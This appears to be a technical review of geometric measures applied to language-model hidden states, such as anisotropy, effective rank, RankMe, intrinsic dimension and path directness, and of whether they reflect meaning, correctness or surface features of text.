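# What Geometric Properties of Hidden States Track in Language Models

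## Hidden states and the measures of their shape

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next token is, given some text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token by a list of numbers, called the token's hidden state, and recomputes that list at every layer, or successive stage of processing. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

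A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the hidden states of many tokens form a cloud of points. Researchers summarise such clouds with single figures: how similarly the vectors point, how many directions the cloud occupies, how long the vectors are, and how straight a path they trace from one token to the next. Much of the appeal of these figures is that they take little computation and need no labelled examples. Researchers have proposed using them to choose the most useful layer of a model, catch wrong answers and detect when training has damaged a model. Whether the figures can do any of this depends on what they respond to, and researchers disagree about that.

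### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all the models in question are decoder transformers, which start by looking up a fixed vector for each token. Each layer then takes the token's current vector, computes an update and adds it to that vector. Because layers only add, we can think of each token as having a single running vector that passes through the whole model. Researchers call this vector the residual stream.

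The update has two parts, attention and a small network called the MLP. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of positive weights, summing to 1, over that token and the ones before it. The token then receives a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The MLP works on each token separately.

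As a result, two positions in a text are special. The last token can draw on everything before it, and the model uses its final vector to predict what comes next. The first token can draw only on itself. In many models it is a fixed marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, whose hidden state at a given layer is the same whatever text follows and so carries no information about the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) documents that in many models this hidden state is by far the longest vector in the middle layers. Whether a researcher includes it in the cloud therefore matters a good deal.

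### Two kinds of cloud

The within-text cloud holds the hidden states of all tokens in one text at one layer, so a text of 200 tokens gives 200 points. The across-text cloud holds the hidden state of each text's last token, also at one layer, so each text gives one point. For example, in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) ran 5,000 prompts per dataset through each model and kept only the last-token vector of each prompt, which gave a cloud of 5,000 points at every layer.

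Findings about within-text clouds do not generally transfer to across-text clouds, or vice versa, though arguments about one often cite findings about the other. If the token vectors of each text all point in one direction, but that direction differs from text to text, each within-text cloud is as narrow as it can be, while the across-text cloud may be wide. Conversely, if every prompt in a dataset ends with the word "Answer:", the last-token vectors may sit close together even if the tokens within each prompt vary widely.

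*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measures both kinds, calling them "prompt entropy" and "dataset entropy". For dataset entropy, it averages all the token vectors of a text instead of taking the last one. The paper also proves that texts with widely spread tokens should yield a widely spread dataset, but the proof assumes inputs drawn from a perfectly round Gaussian distribution and a model that treats all directions alike. Real text and real models don't meet these conditions.

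Some studies pool tokens from many texts into one cloud. A cloud of N points can occupy at most N directions, so any count of directions for a 50-token text in a 4,096-dimensional model is limited to 50. A longer text has a higher limit, regardless of its content.

### Length and direction

The simplest measure is the length, or norm, of a single vector:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + …)

Anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions, has two common definitions. The first uses the cosine similarity of two vectors,

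cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Averaging it over all pairs in a cloud gives a figure near 0 if directions are evenly spread and near 1 if the cloud is a narrow cone. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, applied this to randomly chosen words in three early models. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 through layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, so that two unrelated words had almost the same direction.

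Ethayarajh subtracts the average cosine between random pairs of words before interpreting how similar a word's vectors are across sentences. For example, if one word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, but random pairs of words average 0.99, the word's vectors are less similar to each other than the vectors of random pairs are.

The second definition needs singular values, on which most of the remaining measures also rest. Write the N hidden states as the rows of a matrix. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … describe how the cloud divides among perpendicular directions: σ₁² is the cloud's total squared length along the one direction that captures most of it, σ₂² the total along the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The squares add up to the summed squared length of all the vectors. The leading direction's share is then

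p₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

and a value near 1 means that the cloud lies almost on a line through the origin.

The two measures usually rise together, but not always. If half the vectors point one way and half point exactly the opposite way, the leading share is 1 while the average cosine is about 0. Cosine also ignores length, so every vector counts equally, whereas in the leading share a vector 100 times longer than the others counts as much as 10,000 of them.

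### Centring

Centring means subtracting the cloud's mean vector from every point before computing anything else. It changes what is being measured. For example, the points (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0) all lie far from the origin in nearly the same direction, so without centring, the leading direction accounts for 99.5% of their total squared length. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), leaves a symmetrical cross in which each axis accounts for half.

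Uncentred measures thus mostly describe the direction that all points share, and centred ones describe the spread around it. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how alike language models' answers are, reports its counts of directions for centred vectors, and its appendix notes that the mean direction otherwise dominates the result. When all vectors have length 1, the average cosine is exactly 1 minus the total variance around the mean, a relation that Wang (2026) gives in a slightly different scaling in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*. Average cosine is in that sense a measure of the mean, and it cannot be interpreted in the usual way after the mean is removed.

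Skean et al. and Queipo-de-Llano et al. compute their entropies on uncentred clouds, while Wang centres the cloud for one measure but not for another. Wang also remarks that researchers rarely report whether their implementations centre it.

### Counting directions

Ordinary matrix rank counts the non-zero singular values. This count is almost useless for real data, because tiny noise makes all of them non-zero. The measures below replace it with a graded quantity.

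Matrix entropy treats the shares of squared length as if they were probabilities:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, with pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σσ²

The entropy H is 0 when the cloud lies along one direction and log r when it is spread equally over r directions. Effective rank converts this entropy to a number of directions by taking exp(H). It is called eigenvalue effective rank because the squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the cloud's second-moment matrix (for a centred cloud, of its covariance matrix, up to a constant).

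RankMe has the same form but leaves out the squaring:

RankMe = exp(−Σ sₖ log sₖ), with sₖ = σₖ / Σσ

In *RankMe* (2022), Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues proposed the RankMe measure as a way to choose training settings for image models without labelled data. They warned that one should use it only to compare runs of the same training method, since rank is not the only thing that affects performance. Roy and Vetterli had already defined the formula for signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007), using singular values without squaring them, and called it effective rank. Some authors still use that name for it, including Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, who also divide by the largest possible rank to get a figure between 0 and 1. It is safest to reserve "effective rank" for the eigenvalue version and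 "RankMe" for the singular-value version.

The participation ratio dispenses with logarithms. With eigenvalues λⱼ = σⱼ²,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is n. If one of the n eigenvalues shrinks slightly, PR falls to between n − 1 and n, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of rank.

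A cloud with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 shows how much these figures differ. RankMe uses the singular values themselves, so the shares are 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The other measures use their squares, 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the shares are 9/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12.

| Measure | Computed from | Value for 3, 1, 1, 1 | Value for 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | non-zero σ | 4 | 4 |
| RankMe | σ | 3.46 | 4 |
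| Effective rank | σ² | 2.31 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | σ² | 1.71 | 4 |
| Matrix entropy (natural log) | σ² | 0.84 | 1.39 |
| Leading direction's share | σ² | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The rank of this cloud is therefore 3.46 by RankMe, 2.31 by effective rank and 1.71 by participation ratio. Squaring makes large values larger relative to small ones, so on the same matrix effective rank never exceeds RankMe, and the participation ratio never exceeds effective rank. *Layer by Layer* contains a theorem that reverses the first inequality, making RankMe, the singular-value version, the lower bound. This cloud is a counterexample, since 3.46 is greater than 2.31. The proof is wrong because it requires the singular values and their squares both to sum to 1, which is possible only when exactly one singular value is non-zero. The entropies that Skean and colleagues measured do not depend on the theorem.

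On real hidden states, the two measures can differ by a factor of more than 100. Wang pooled about 31,000 tokens from 256 texts at layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 1,024-dimensional hidden states. The leading direction held 99.5% of the variance. Effective rank was 1.06 and RankMe was 120.13. Centring explains almost none of this difference, since RankMe on the centred hidden states was 121.24. The difference comes from the squaring. Describing this layer as "low rank" or "high rank" is therefore uninformative unless the measure is named.

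The measures also differ in how much weight they give to the many low-variance directions. RankMe gives them the most weight and the participation ratio gives them the least, so the ranking of two clouds of hidden states can reverse when a researcher switches measures.

### Paths

All the measures so far ignore order. Shuffle the points and none of them changes. Path measures instead follow the hidden state from token to token at a fixed layer, as a sequence h₀, h₁, …, hₙ, usually while the model writes out its reasoning. (Other studies follow a single token upwards through the layers, which is a different path with a fixed number of steps.)

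Directness is the net displacement divided by the length of the path:

D = ‖hₙ − h₀‖ / Σ ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖

The ratio of a path's net displacement to its total length is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a path that returns to its start. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) computes this ratio from the residual stream at every tenth generated token. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) calls it "TAS" and computes it from every token at the middle layer.

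The number of steps strongly affects this ratio. If each step went in an independent random direction, the path length would grow in proportion to the number of steps n but the displacement only in proportion to √n, so directness would fall roughly as 1/√n. A random path of 100 steps would have a directness of about 0.1, and one of 400 steps about 0.05.

The term "curvature" is used more loosely, for at least three quantities. Skean and colleagues average the angle between successive steps over the text, so a higher value means a more crooked path. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) uses the cosine of that angle, so a higher value means a straighter path, and its steps run between turns of a conversation rather than between tokens. Gjølbye and colleagues use Menger curvature, the reciprocal of the radius of the circle through three successive points. They report its standard deviation along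 the path, which measures how unevenly the path bends rather than how much. Readers therefore need to know which measure a paper uses to interpret a claim that curvature "rises" with some property.

### Intrinsic dimension

The rank measures count linear directions. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral extends in three directions, although two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Intrinsic dimension (ID) is meant to measure the number of coordinates needed, which here is two. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, notes that the concept has no single definition, and in practice its meaning depends largely on the estimator. The usual estimators for language models use distances between near neighbours.

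The most popular is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced. For each point, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and take the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. The idea is that the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius. When d is large, a slightly bigger ball holds much more volume and so catches the next point almost at once, and the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first. If the points have constant density out as far as the second neighbour, the share of ratios below a given μ is

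F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

and the density itself drops out. Setting F to one half gives the median ratio, 2^(1/d). That is 1.414 in two dimensions, 1.072 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. Read backwards, a median ratio of 1.072 means that d is about 10, or in general d = log 2 / log μ.

Facco and colleagues use all the ratios, not only the median. They sort the ratios, plot −log(1 − F) against log μ, and take the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin as d. They drop the largest 10% of ratios because a few extreme values can distort the fit. In a heavy-tailed test set with 20 true dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 with those points and 22.16 without them. On a rolled-up sheet of 2,500 points, the method gave 2.01. A common alternative computes d without fitting a line, by dividing the number of points by the sum of log μ. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal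 neighbourhood identification* (2024) gives this formula.

The maximum likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, is older and uses more neighbours. Around each point it compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distances to all the closer ones:

1/d = average of log(rₖ / rⱼ) over j = 1, …, k − 1

Larger k gives a steadier estimate but requires the density to be constant over a wider region.

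GRIDE, from *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021), extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours. It takes the ratio of each point's distances to its 2k-th and k-th nearest neighbours, then searches numerically for the dimension d that makes the observed ratios most likely. With k = 1 it is TwoNN. Increasing k estimates the dimension at a larger scale. This matters because a thin sheet with a little noise in many other directions looks two-dimensional from a distance and many-dimensional close up, and TwoNN, which uses only the closest neighbours, can end up measuring the noise. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) therefore tries a range of k and picks one where the estimate levels off. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni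 and Macocco, 2026) uses k for the farther neighbour, so its k = 128 compares the 128th neighbour with the 64th.

Whether any of these estimators recovers the true dimension of a cloud of hidden states is itself in dispute.

### Judging a score, and reading a property directly

Many of the claims about these measures are that they separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard metric for this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose that a score is meant to be higher for wrong answers, and that two wrong answers score 5 and 3 while two right answers score 4 and 1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the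 score is informative but tends to be higher for negative cases. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not supply a threshold for raising an alarm. When errors are rare, a score with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

A linear probe is the natural alternative to a geometric measure. A researcher collects hidden states with known labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", fits a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum predicts the label, and tests the probe on held-out examples. The premise, as Ethayarajh puts it in describing earlier work, is that if such a simple model can predict a property, the hidden states must already encode it. Unlike geometric measures, a probe needs labels, but it can find a property that lies along a direction with too little variation to affect the overall shape of the cloud. Gjølbye and colleagues use both methods on the same models,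 with probes to predict a problem's difficulty from the last token of the prompt and path measures applied to the reasoning that follows.

### Four candidate answers

There are four main accounts of what the measures respond to.

One account ties the shape of a cloud of hidden states to meaning, specifically to how much abstract content the model is working with at that layer. Osman and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that intrinsic dimension rises sharply in the intermediate layers and interpreted the rise as the stage at which a model integrates abstract linguistic information. Skean and colleagues, working with entropy, argue that the middle layers balance keeping useful features against discarding noise.

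A second quantity these measures are said to track is confidence, or correctness. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) argues that when a model is confident in a valid line of reasoning, its hidden states move steadily in one direction, so displacement grows in proportion to the number of steps and curvature goes to zero. Similar claims exist for intrinsic dimension, which is said to be higher for invented answers than for true ones.

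In the third account, the shape comes from a few oversized coordinates and one token. Some coordinates have values much larger than the rest in every hidden state (outlier dimensions), and others become extremely large on particular tokens, usually the first (massive activations). Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single vector with a large enough norm gives the within-text cloud a dominant direction and so lowers its entropy, whatever the other tokens contain.

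The last is that the measures mostly reflect simple properties of the text, such as its length and vocabulary. Longer texts produce longer and less direct paths. Gjølbye and colleagues use this to explain why harder problems, which have longer solutions, at first seem to produce less direct paths. Vocabulary also affects the measures. Osman and colleagues found that nouns have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in ordinary text, but a lower one when both samples contain the same number of distinct words, repeated equally often.

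## The case that the shape reflects meaning

The case that shape reflects meaning rests mainly on intrinsic dimension. In a trained model, the dimension of the across-text cloud usually rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle and then falls. Supporters think the model organises texts by grammar and content rather than by their particular words as the dimension rises, then converts the result into a prediction as it falls.

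### Early results from proteins and images

The account's recent history starts with transformers trained on protein sequences and images rather than language, which Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. They averaged the token vectors of each protein or image into one point and estimated the dimension of the resulting set of points with TwoNN. In the largest protein model, the dimension climbed to about 32 in the first third of the layers, dropped to between 5 and 7, and stayed low until it rose near the output. In the largest image model, it also peaked at 32, then dipped to 22 about 40% of the way through the layers.

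To find which layers represent meaning, the researchers measured the share of each item's nearest neighbours that had the same label. For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group with common ancestry and similar structure, and the count excluded close relatives. The overlap was about 0.8 on the low plateau and 0.4 at the last hidden layer. For images, the label was the type of object shown, and in the largest model the overlap peaked at 0.35, near the dip.

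Valeriani and colleagues therefore argued that the low-dimensional layers after the peak represent meaning, and proposed using the dip in dimension to choose the most useful layer without labels. Their test on language was only preliminary. In Llama-2-70B, sentences from film reviews had the most neighbours with the same sentiment at the first minimum of the dimension curve, about 30% of the way through the model.

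### The abstraction phase

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion: in language models, the meaning first appears in the peak itself. (This is the work that Osman and colleagues cite by its 2025 publication date.)

They used OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, which come from different families but all have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens, in five batches of 10,000, from each of three corpora: novels, Wikipedia, and the Pile, a mixture of web pages, code, books and papers. They kept the last token's vector at every layer and estimated dimension with GRIDE. They chose by eye a neighbourhood size where the estimate levelled off, often k = 32.

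The estimates were in the tens, far below 4,096. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second, usually smaller peak near the output, which Cheng and colleagues did not explain.

To find out what happens at the peak, they trained a small neural-network classifier on each layer for five tasks. Two tested surface features of the text, namely the sentence's length and which of 1,000 chosen words it contains. Accuracy on sentence length began to fall steeply at the start of the peak or shortly before it. Accuracy on word content also dropped as the dimension rose, and tended to recover after the peak.

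The other three tasks concerned grammar and sense. The classifier had to tell whether two neighbouring words had changed places, whether two clauses were in the wrong order, and whether a random noun or verb had replaced the original, as in "a sense of chalk and tranquility". Accuracy on these tasks reached roughly its maximum within the peak. The accuracy of linear classifiers for toxic comments and film review sentiment also levelled off there.

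OPT provides the most persuasive evidence. Its peak comes about ten layers later than in the other models, and so do the loss of surface information and the gain in information about grammar and meaning. If the peak and these changes coincided only because each occurs at a typical depth, they should not have shifted together in OPT.

Cheng and colleagues also compared neighbours across layers, using a measure called information imbalance. They found each text's nearest neighbour at one layer and ranked how close that neighbour was at another. The measure is near 0 when neighbours carry over from one layer to the other and near 1 when they are unrelated. Texts that were neighbours at the peak were typically far apart at the first layer, so the peak layers group texts by something other than the input. This alone is weak evidence for abstraction, because the last token's vector starts out representing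 only that token, and its neighbours must change once attention mixes in the context. The peak layers of different models also had similar neighbours, which is stronger evidence.

Lastly, they related the peak to how well each model predicts text. Surprisal is the average negative log probability that a model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, an earlier peak went with lower surprisal (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). A higher peak did too, but less clearly (−0.46, p = 0.09). The 15 points come from only five models, so they are not independent, and both p-values probably overstate the evidence.

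The disagreement between Cheng and colleagues and Valeriani and colleagues over the peak and dip may result from their different methods, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and counted neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained classifiers. A neighbour count detects a property only if that property dominates the distances between points, but a trained classifier can detect it even if it does not. A high-dimensional layer could therefore contain a lot of meaning that a neighbour count misses.

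### What shuffled text and untrained networks rule out

Two controls indicate that the peak in the middle layers depends on both training and coherent input, so the architecture alone does not produce it. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the order of all the tokens in each corpus, cut the result into 20-token sequences and ran these through the same trained models. The dimension stayed low throughout. They also followed Pythia through training and found that the peak grew as training went on. They report no peak in untrained models, though the earliest checkpoint whose settings they list is step 512 of 143,000.

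A technical worry about the shuffling result is that the neighbourhood size, k, sometimes differed between ordinary and shuffled text. For Llama on the novels, k was 32 for ordinary text and 128 for shuffled text. But for OPT and Pythia on the novels, k was the same for both, and ordinary text still had a clearly higher peak.

Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs in the corpus, so word frequency alone cannot produce the peak either. But shuffling removes grammar, sense, familiar word pairs, a consistent topic and any resemblance to the training data, and the drop in dimension could come from losing any of these. Testing the model on grammatical nonsense would better separate these possible causes.

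These controls hold vocabulary and word frequency roughly constant, so they also cannot show how much of a difference between two ordinary text datasets is due to vocabulary and how much to meaning. The reversal that Osman and colleagues found between nouns and prepositions shows that vocabulary can matter a great deal.

### Middle layers as embeddings

If the middle layers contain the most abstract content, they should also produce the best embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts in tasks such as classification and clustering. Skean and colleagues tested this on 32 tasks, using every layer of several models. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

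They point to both the middle layers' balance between useful features and noise and the last layer's specialisation in predicting tokens. Their main geometric evidence for the balance is the compression valley, the drop in the matrix entropy of the within-text cloud. In Pythia, the valley deepens during training and is deeper in larger models. Among five image models, only the one trained to predict the next patch of an image, as language models predict the next token, had a valley. It was also the only one whose accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

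Cheng and colleagues found that the across-text cloud expands in the middle layers, while Skean and colleagues found that the within-text cloud compresses there. Both results can hold because they concern different clouds.

The evidence that middle layers perform better is solid, but the evidence linking this to entropy is much weaker. BERT, which reads text in both directions, and Mamba, which does not use attention, also perform best in their middle layers. Yet BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's is fairly flat, so middle layers can perform best without an entropy valley. Skean and colleagues report strong correlations between their measures and task scores in Pythia-410M, but that model has only 24 layers, and two curves that both bend in the middle will correlate whatever the cause. They plot distance correlation, which also does not show whether high or low entropy goes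 with better scores.

Entropy is also open to different interpretations. In Pythia, low entropy in the middle layers is interpreted as useful compression. In Qwen 2.5-Math, a model with extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, higher entropy than in the base model is interpreted as a sign that the model retains more context. The drop in entropy in the middle layers may also have a simpler cause, the very long first-token vector that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe.

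### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions let researchers separate what a text is about from the answer the model will give. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) used 9,181 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They compared models given only the question, models given up to five solved examples first (few-shot prompting), and models fine-tuned on such questions.

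In Llama-3-8B the dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak near layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 14 with the bare question, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. Doimo and colleagues also grouped the last-token vectors into clusters at each layer. The clusters tended to match the subject of the question before the peak, but after it they matched the letter of the answer, most clearly in the fine-tuned models.

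The match with subjects was closest under few-shot prompting. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, Llama-3-8B scored 0.82 with five examples and less than 0.27 with none. Some of this gain may come from wording the prompts share rather than from meaning. The pool of examples has exactly five per subject, so if each question's examples come from its own subject, as is usual, every five-example prompt on a subject contains the same five solved questions.

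Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied the second half of this process in 28 models. They applied the model's own output step to the hidden state at each layer to see whether it already gave the right answer. The dimension of the MLP outputs typically rose, peaked and fell across the layers, and the answer became readable at or soon after the peak. The dimension of the residual stream changed more gradually. Joshi and colleagues interpret the fall as the model settling on a decision, though they stress that the evidence is correlational.

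A falling dimension fits that interpretation, but it can be explained largely without reference to meaning. Near the output, the last token's vector has to encode one of a few letters, so the cloud of vectors from thousands of varied questions should become simpler even if the model is guessing. Joshi and colleagues report that the hump appears only where accuracy is well above the baseline, which counts against this explanation. But in arithmetic tasks with larger Pythia models, accuracy started to rise after a low point in dimension, not after a peak. Among models that beat the baseline, the final layer's dimension also did not correlate with accuracy.

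### Sentences with the same words

The best way to separate grammar from vocabulary is to keep the words fixed and change the structure. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this with English sentence pairs in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*. They applied TwoNN to last-token vectors from six models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters.

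One comparison used sentences whose clauses were joined either by "and", which places them side by side, or by "that", which nests each clause inside the one before. The two dimension curves overlapped at first, then separated in or just before the layers where ordinary text has its peak (much earlier in Qwen), and the nested sentences stayed higher from there on. Because the sentences were otherwise identical, differences in length, final word or overall vocabulary cannot explain this.

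Another comparison used two arrangements of the same eight words. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people to process than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", because a clause separates the subject from its verb. The harder version had the higher dimension, but only up to the layer where dimension peaks for ordinary text. After that the curves merged, and in four of the six models they crossed. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the easier sentence's dimension rises late because its last word lies inside a nested clause. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

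The third comparison was between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. In "The friend of the mother who gave birth", either the friend or the mother could have given birth. If "friend" is replaced with "boy", only the mother could have. Ambiguous sentences tended to have a slightly higher dimension, but this had no clear link to the peak.

They also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the predicted next word changed. Removing a layer generally affected nested sentences more than flat ones, and in four models the damage was clearly greater within the peak. The other two comparisons showed no such difference. The nested-sentence result is the closest this literature comes to causal evidence, but it shows that the layers matter for nested sentences, not that the layers' dimension does.

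The dimension might instead reflect how unexpected the text is, since the more complex sentences also had higher surprisal in every model and every comparison. Surprisal cannot be the whole explanation, because shuffled text is even harder to predict and has a low dimension. Baroni and colleagues also note that the absolute dimension largely followed text length. It was highest for 100-word passages, lower for 18-word sentences and lowest for shorter sentences, so only comparisons between matched sentences are safe to interpret.

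Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) studied the question in ordinary text in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*. For each excerpt, they estimated a dimension from its 1,000 nearest neighbors among 15,000 reference excerpts. They then tried to predict that dimension from 46 features, of which 43 describe length, parts of speech and sentence structure, and three describe word frequency. The predictions were best in the middle layers. The table gives R² for those layers, which is the share of the variation in dimension between held-out excerpts that the features predicted, where 1 is perfect.

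| Model | All 46 features | Without word frequency | Without length and other surface features | 46 common words instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.505 | 0.504 | 0.476 | 0.274 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.527 | 0.323 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.439 | 0.439 | 0.416 | 0.258 |

Grammar thus predicts dimension much better than a short word list does, and word frequency adds almost nothing. This is good evidence that dimension depends on more than vocabulary. But the list has only 46 words, and a richer one might narrow the gap. Domenichelli and colleagues also acknowledge that grammatical features are hard to separate from topic and genre. In the early layers, the number of tokens was the best single predictor.

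### Locating meaning and measuring it

The evidence supports the claim that the peak's location shows where grammar and content become readable in a model, but not the claim that its height shows how much meaning a layer contains. Even the claim about location has exceptions. Llama-2-7B has no peak on the MMLU questions, yet its clusters go through the same change in the middle of the network as the other models' clusters.

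Most of the evidence against treating dimension as a measure of meaning comes from the same studies. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the classifiers for grammar and sense stayed near their best performance as dimension fell after its peak. If dimension measured meaning, the later layers should have lost much of it. In Llama-3-8B with five examples, the clusters matched the subjects best around layer 3 or 4, long before dimension peaked at layer 16. Fine-tuned models had the highest peak, but their early-layer clusters mixed the subjects together.

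Individual excerpts show the same pattern. In the middle layers, Domenichelli and colleagues found lower dimension in excerpts with many common nouns and long words, which tended to be technical or expository. Excerpts with more pronouns and explicit subjects, often informal or narrative, had higher dimension. Using high dimension as a sign of abstract content would therefore tend to rank an informal anecdote as more abstract than a technical explanation.

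## The case that the shape reflects confidence and correctness

A detector that could identify wrong answers from hidden states alone would need no labelled examples, second model or database of facts, and it could flag an error while the model was still generating the answer. Several groups report measures that identify wrong answers this way to some degree. In their results, wrong answers tend to have a higher intrinsic dimension, or token vectors that spread over more directions.

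These claims often conflate correctness, confidence and difficulty. Correctness is whether an answer agrees with the facts. Confidence is how strongly the model favours that answer over the alternatives, and a model can be confident and wrong. Difficulty is a property of the question. Because models answer harder questions wrong more often, a score that tracks only difficulty will still separate right from wrong answers in a set of questions of mixed difficulty.

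### Lower dimension for true answers

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, gave Llama-2 models 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and kept the last-token hidden state of each answer. To get a dimension for each answer, they applied Levina and Bickel's formula to each hidden state separately, using its 500 nearest neighbours among those of the other answers. This local intrinsic dimension is high when all the neighbours lie at nearly the same distance from the hidden state.

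When the prompts contained no solved examples, this score, corrected for uneven density, reached an average AUROC of 0.75 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.76 for the 13-billion one. The best alternative, semantic entropy, averaged 0.69 and 0.74. It samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree. A classifier trained on 3,000 labelled answers per dataset scored about 0.62 for both models.

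The method needs no truth labels, even to choose a layer, because Yin and colleagues use the layer just after the one where the dimensions are highest. It does need other answers as neighbours, but these can come from a different dataset. When they did, AUROC stayed between 0.72 and 0.77.

Yin and colleagues suggest that true answers are closer to natural human text and so have more structure, while a wrong answer mixes a human-written prompt with text the model made up. To test this, they gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it finish. For a question about who played the title role in the Flint films, the correct answer, James Coburn, had a dimension of 4.79 at its last token, and the model's own wrong answer, John Cusack, had 5.05. Given "James", the model continued with "Garner", and the dimension rose to 6.98. They report that these mixed answers usually have the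 highest dimension, but give only a few examples.

They also found that correct reference answers had a lower dimension than the model's wrong answers at every position in the text. This comparison is hard to interpret because the two groups also differed in who wrote them and in how closely they resembled the neighbours, which were themselves correct reference answers.

Another possible explanation for the main result is that the score detects unusual answers, which are more often wrong. AUROC kept rising as the number of neighbours approached the size of the whole dataset, and at that point the measure is no longer local. A high value then mostly means that all the other answers lie at similar distances, which is typical of an outlier. If so, the score would still be useful, but it would be a poor measure of how many coordinates an answer needs.

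### The volume of the token cloud

LLM-Check, a set of detection scores that Sriramanan and colleagues published in 2024, uses the within-text cloud instead. Its hidden score starts from the Gram matrix G, the table of dot products between every pair of the text's N token vectors. It takes the logarithm of the determinant and divides by N:

hidden score = (1/N) log det G = (1/N) Σ log σᵢ²

The second form follows because the determinant of G is the product of the squared singular values. This determinant is also the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the token vectors.

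The score is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the σᵢ². A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, and equals it only when all the values are equal. If the total squared length S is fixed, the ordinary mean is S/N, so the score is highest, at log(S/N), when the cloud spreads evenly over all its directions. The score falls as the spread concentrates in a few directions. For example, squared singular values of 9, 1, 1 and 1 have a product of 9 and a score of 0.55, while 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same total but a product of 81 and a score of 1.10.

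But the score depends on size as well as shape. Doubling every vector adds log 4, or about 1.39, without changing the shape. The score is also very sensitive to minor directions, since halving the smallest singular value lowers it as much as halving the largest. Dividing by N doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable between texts of different lengths.

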